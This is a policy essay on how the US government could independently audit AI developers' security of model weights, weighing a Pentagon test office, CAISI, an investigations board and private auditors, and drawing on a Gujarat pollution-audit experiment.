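At a public event on 17 November, Gottheimer said outside testing organizations can help developers but don't have the capacity or the security clearances to replace government reviews. He's probably right about most of them today. A small nonprofit can't put dozens of specialists into several companies at once or read intelligence reports about Chinese operations against those companies.

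But the government decides who gets a clearance. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it could clear a testing organization's staff the same way. That would be slow, though the Pentagon is already trying to speed up clearances for startups. Capacity depends largely on money, and government offices such as FedRAMP and CDAO are short of staff as well. A House bill reported in the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* would require large developers to pay for independent audits, which would give the testing organizations a reason to grow.

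Outsiders may also end up with better access than the Pentagon has. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said his company would provide desks, badges and laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment. Someone who works in the building every day can notice that engineers share passwords, which a quarterly certification is unlikely to reveal. But the developers offered this access voluntarily and can presumably withdraw it, while a contract or a law would bind them.

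Much of the work doesn't require secret knowledge. An assessor without a clearance can count the people who can copy the model weights, check whether the storage is connected to an outside network, and try to get data out without being noticed. Clearances matter most near the top of RAND's scale. In mid-2026 outside estimates still put the leading developers around SL3, so an uncleared auditor could find plenty for them to fix.

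Gottheimer was also arguing for review by the government, not specifically by the customer. A team with security clearances in a department that buys little AI would answer his objection as well as one at the Pentagon. The hard part would be getting the NSA to share what it knows with that team, because an intelligence agency has good reasons to limit who learns which attacks it has seen and how it saw them. The NSA might insist on running the most sensitive tests itself, and the government would then have to decide who else could read the results.

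## Ways to separate the assessment from the purchase

Assessors can work in a different department from the office that wants a product and still depend on that office for their budget, their promotions or their access to the vendor. To judge how independent they are, one can ask:

- Who chooses the assessors and decides what they examine?
- Who pays them, and who can cut their budget?
- Who can edit their report or keep other people from reading it?
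- Who can go ahead with the purchase despite the report?
- Does that person have to put the decision and the reasons on record?

Somebody has to be able to overrule the assessors, because a commander may have good reasons to use a model whose developer guards it badly. But if nobody records the override, outsiders can't dispute it. When FedRAMP authorized Microsoft's GCC High, it at least recorded its reasons, though Microsoft had hired the outside firms that tested the product.

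### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment on whether it matters who picks and pays the assessor. In Gujarat, a state in western India, plants likely to pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit to the regulator every year, and they normally hire and pay the auditor themselves. The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants in two industrial regions.

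The existing system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore presumably not taking all the measurements.

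For two years, about half the plants, chosen at random, followed new audit rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the colleges'. Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules.

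| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | about 29% | about 5% |

The repeat readings ruled out the possibility that plants were aiming to come in just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules, so the reform didn't work just by attracting more honest firms. Pollution also fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants. These plants had reason to worry about an accurate report, since the regulator had cut off the water or power of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study.

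The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on each other. Plants could still have bribed auditors if the only change had been higher pay. If the colleges had repeated the auditors' readings but nothing else had changed, a reputation for leniency would still have brought auditors business.

In Gujarat, the audited companies paid their auditors. The Pentagon, by contrast, pays the vendor, and its assessors draw a government salary whatever they find. They may feel pressure from bosses who want the product, but this is probably weaker than the temptation to sell a clean report. The roughly 80 percent fall in false reports in Gujarat is therefore a poor guide to how much bias a reform could remove from federal assessments, or whether there is much to remove.

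Here too, assessors are probably more truthful when the people who want a good result can't choose or dismiss them, and when someone else may repeat their work. This applies most directly to the outside firms that vendors hire for FedRAMP reviews. The Pentagon could apply it to its own staff by giving the purchasing office no say over assessors' assignments, budgets and promotions, and by having another team repeat some of the checks.

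Weight security has no single reading, so it is harder to measure twice than pollution. But a second team could count the people who can copy the weights, or try to move a large file out of storage, and compare its results with the first team's. The Gujarat data also suggest that it would be a warning sign if the Pentagon required SL3 and its assessors reported that every supplier had just reached it. The suppliers might really have built to the standard, or the assessors might have reported the result everyone wanted. Repeating the inspections would help show which explanation was right.

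### A test office inside the department

The Pentagon already has an office with most of this independence, at least formally. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poor testing of weapons such as the M16 rifle, according to an August letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

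The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must give Congress his reasons if he removes one (Counsel Stack, *10 U.S.C. § 139*). The director may take concerns to the Secretary of Defense without any other official's approval (official copy, govinfo). The director and staff are independent of every official responsible for acquisition, specifically including the under secretary for research and engineering (PolicyRisk). Michael, who oversees CDAO, holds that post.

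An older version of the testing law, in OpenJurist's *10 USC 2399*, requires the director to send the report to the Secretary and Congress as soon as practicable even if the Pentagon decides to use or buy a major weapon before the report is finished.

None of this protected the office's staff from cuts. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The cut was larger in authorized civilian positions, which fell from 126 to 30 before rising to 45 by September 2025. Hegseth also ended contractor support within seven days, Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the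 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" were affecting the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly.

The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Part of the drop came from programs that had finished testing or ended, rather than from the smaller staff. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the remaining programs. Staff told GAO they were covering more programs, sometimes in unfamiliar fields. For about two months they also couldn't access the central test data, which a contractor managed. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", though it hadn't confirmed a case.

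By the end of July 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website, including some that had been available for years. People now need a Pentagon access card to read them. A defense official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American vulnerabilities from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Critics saw the removal as an effort to avoid oversight.

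The official's reason would be a fairly good one in the case of weight security, since a detailed report on how to get at a developer's weights would help someone steal them. But it doesn't justify keeping the report from Congress. The Office of Senator Warren pointed out that when the director's report is classified, the law also requires an unclassified version for Congress. For AI suppliers, that version could include each company's security level but leave out how to break in.

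The main objection to this arrangement is that a Secretary who wants speed can underfund and understaff the testers without interfering with their findings. Congress already requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, and it could also set a minimum staff and budget in law. Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who signed the letter, argue that the department isn't complying, and they say that as of May 2026 it hadn't given GAO a justification for the cuts. GAO also raised the question of whether the director has enough authority over the office's staffing. A fixed minimum number of staff would be harder to evade than a duty to ask for "sufficient" money.

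The office would also need a new duty to inspect AI developers, because its current job is to test what the Pentagon acquires. That duty should apply to any supplier of a closed model, however the Pentagon buys it. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a faster purchasing route, and its staff feared that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. The Pentagon's 2025 AI awards were for prototypes, which could raise the same problem.

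### An agency that isn't waiting for the product

CAISI doesn't run military operations, so no commander is waiting for it to clear a model. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. The department would find it awkward to advertise American AI abroad while one of its offices reported that the companies that make it couldn't keep spies out.

That interest works in both directions. If a foreign competitor steals a model, American companies lose part of their lead, so a department that wants them to succeed also has a reason to care about their security. It also has little reason to prefer one American developer to another. I would expect

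 the temptation at Commerce to be less about softening a bad finding than about keeping it quiet, so CAISI would need a legal duty to send its findings to Congress.

CAISI's reliance on voluntary agreements is probably a bigger problem. A developer that disliked a harsh report could stop cooperating, so CAISI has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a House discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would write CAISI into law. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but CAISI would need a right to inspect developers before it could risk displeasing them. It would also need more people who can inspect a data center, since its published work is mostly about what models can do.

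### A board that investigates afterwards

On 18 November 2026, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the causes of major incidents and recommend ways to prevent more. The bill has rules on members' conflicts of interest and access to information, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. A majority of the board would have to vote for an investigation. The board couldn't regulate anyone. ExecutiveGov adds that nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings, which might make companies more willing to talk.

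Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed a more independent board. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings, ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reported. It would also examine near-misses and failures of government oversight. If a spy stole a model from a supplier that the Pentagon had cleared, a board like this could ask for the Pentagon's assessment as well as the company's logs.

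The prospect of a board's investigation can improve earlier assessments, much as the repeat readings in Gujarat gave auditors a reason to be accurate. An assessor who knows that strangers may read the file after a theft has a reason to write down what looked wrong. The board can investigate a theft only after the weights have been stolen, and only if somebody notices. Known thefts are rare, so the incentive is much stronger if the board also investigates near-misses.

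A board inside CISA would also depend on a shrinking agency. House Democrats say that nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of the workforce, have been "fired, sidelined, or pushed out" since January 2025 (MeriTalk, *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*). A board created by law would be harder to abolish than the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members were dismissed by memo, but a president could still leave its seats empty.

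### Private auditors

The House draft would rely heavily on private auditors. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks and reports on their models' risks. They would also have to hire a CAISI-certified auditor to check that they complied with these transparency rules. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes the audits as twice-yearly.

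An audit of this kind would cover weight security only as far as the rules or the developer's own framework did. A company that promised little about protecting its weights might pass by keeping that promise. To be useful to the Pentagon, the audits would need to check a fixed list of security measures, such as those in RAND's levels, everywhere the developer keeps copies of the weights.

Private auditors have no stake in the Pentagon's plans, but they would have the developer as a client, just as auditors in Gujarat had the plants they audited as clients. The draft's sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced part of it as a bill in July, the Washington Examiner reported. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the FRONTIER Act, that bill would have GAO report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the AI industry. These reports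 would help Congress notice a problem, but that may not be enough to fix it. Gujarat's regulators, auditors and plants all agreed before the experiment that the audits were unreliable, yet the system continued.

Congress could keep private auditors but change who hires them. CAISI could assign each developer an auditor at random, pay the auditor from a fund that all developers contribute to, and send another firm to repeat some of the checks. But with only a few qualified firms, an auditor might still be lenient with a developer that could later hire it for other work, so Congress would have to restrict that work too.

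### The four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Access to the developer | Expertise | Stake in the purchase | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon test office | Through Pentagon contracts, if they allow inspections | Testing weapons; would need the NSA's help with spies | Legally separate from buyers, but under a Secretary who wants speed | Must report to Congress; has taken its annual reports off the public site |
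| CAISI | Voluntary | Testing models; less public experience of inspecting companies | No military need for the product, but its department promotes the industry | No announced duty to publish security findings |
| Investigative board | After an incident; by subpoena under Markey's bill | Depends on its members | None, if its members aren't buyers or suppliers | Markey's bill requires public reports |
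| Private auditors | As a condition of the audit | Ordinary security work; few clearances | None, but the developer is their client | Depends on the law and their contract |

The Pentagon's test office has the best existing legal basis for assessing the department's suppliers, but Congress would need to protect its budget and give it the right to inspect those suppliers. The NSA could lend it experts. CAISI would be better placed to repeat some of the checks because it is outside the department. If something went wrong, a board could examine all the records.

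### A procedure for one vendor

Suppose the Pentagon wants to run a closed model from an invented developer, Alder, on a classified network. It has already decided that suppliers must reach SL3 wherever they keep the weights. The assessment could go like this:

1. Alder agrees in its contract to let assessors into every place that holds the weights, including its research machines and commercial data centers. If it later refuses, the assessors report that they couldn't tell how secure those copies are, and the Pentagon treats this as a failure to reach SL3.
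2. The test office picks five assessors by lot from a pool of its own staff and NSA experts. Congress funds them through a budget that CDAO doesn't control. They have six weeks and a standard list of checks.
3. Alder can correct factual mistakes in writing. The purchasing office can't see the draft, and the assessors log any attempt to discuss it with them.
4. The assessors sign their finding and file a copy with GAO. They report SL3 on the Pentagon's network but only SL2 in Alder's commercial data centers, where 300 engineers can copy the weights. They also list what they didn't have time to check.
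5. CAISI repeats a random fifth of the checks and adds its results to the file. If the two teams disagree, both answers stay in.
6. Only now does the purchasing office see the finding. It can attach a reply but can't change a word.
7. The official in charge can refuse the model, wait for Alder to fix the problem, or override the requirement. An override needs a signed statement of the finding, the reasons for going ahead and the repairs Alder has promised. It goes to the Armed Services committees within seven days and expires after six months.

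The official might be right to override. As with o3 at Los Alamos, refusing to run the model wouldn't stop a spy from taking the copy in Alder's commercial data center. It could make more sense to use the model and require Alder to cut the number of engineers with access from 300 to 30 before the override expires. Congress could object, but it would know what risk the official had accepted.

The procedure would take about two months, but it wouldn't have to delay each new model past Hegseth's 30-day target, because the assessors could do most of the work once a year.

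It also wouldn't take many people. Five assessors working 40 hours a week for six weeks is 1,200 hours, and repeating a fifth of their checks might add 240. For eight suppliers, that comes to 11,520 hours a year, or about six full-time employees, plus travel and support staff. Even if the true number is three times that, the Pentagon would need 18 people, less than a quarter of the 81 civilian positions its test office had lost by September 2025.

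The same rules could restrain an agency that wanted a harsh finding. Before officials announced that a vendor's weights were unsafe, they would need a signed assessment on file, and the vendor would have had a chance to correct the facts. In Anthropic's case, officials made the announcement before the analysis.

Officials could still avoid the procedure by never starting it. According to ExecutiveGov, the Agriculture Department's inspector general found that 73 of 82 identified AI uses had no authorization to operate. Because a written rule may not be enough, the people who run the Pentagon's classified networks should refuse to load a supplier's weights until they have either a filed finding that meets the requirement or a signed override.
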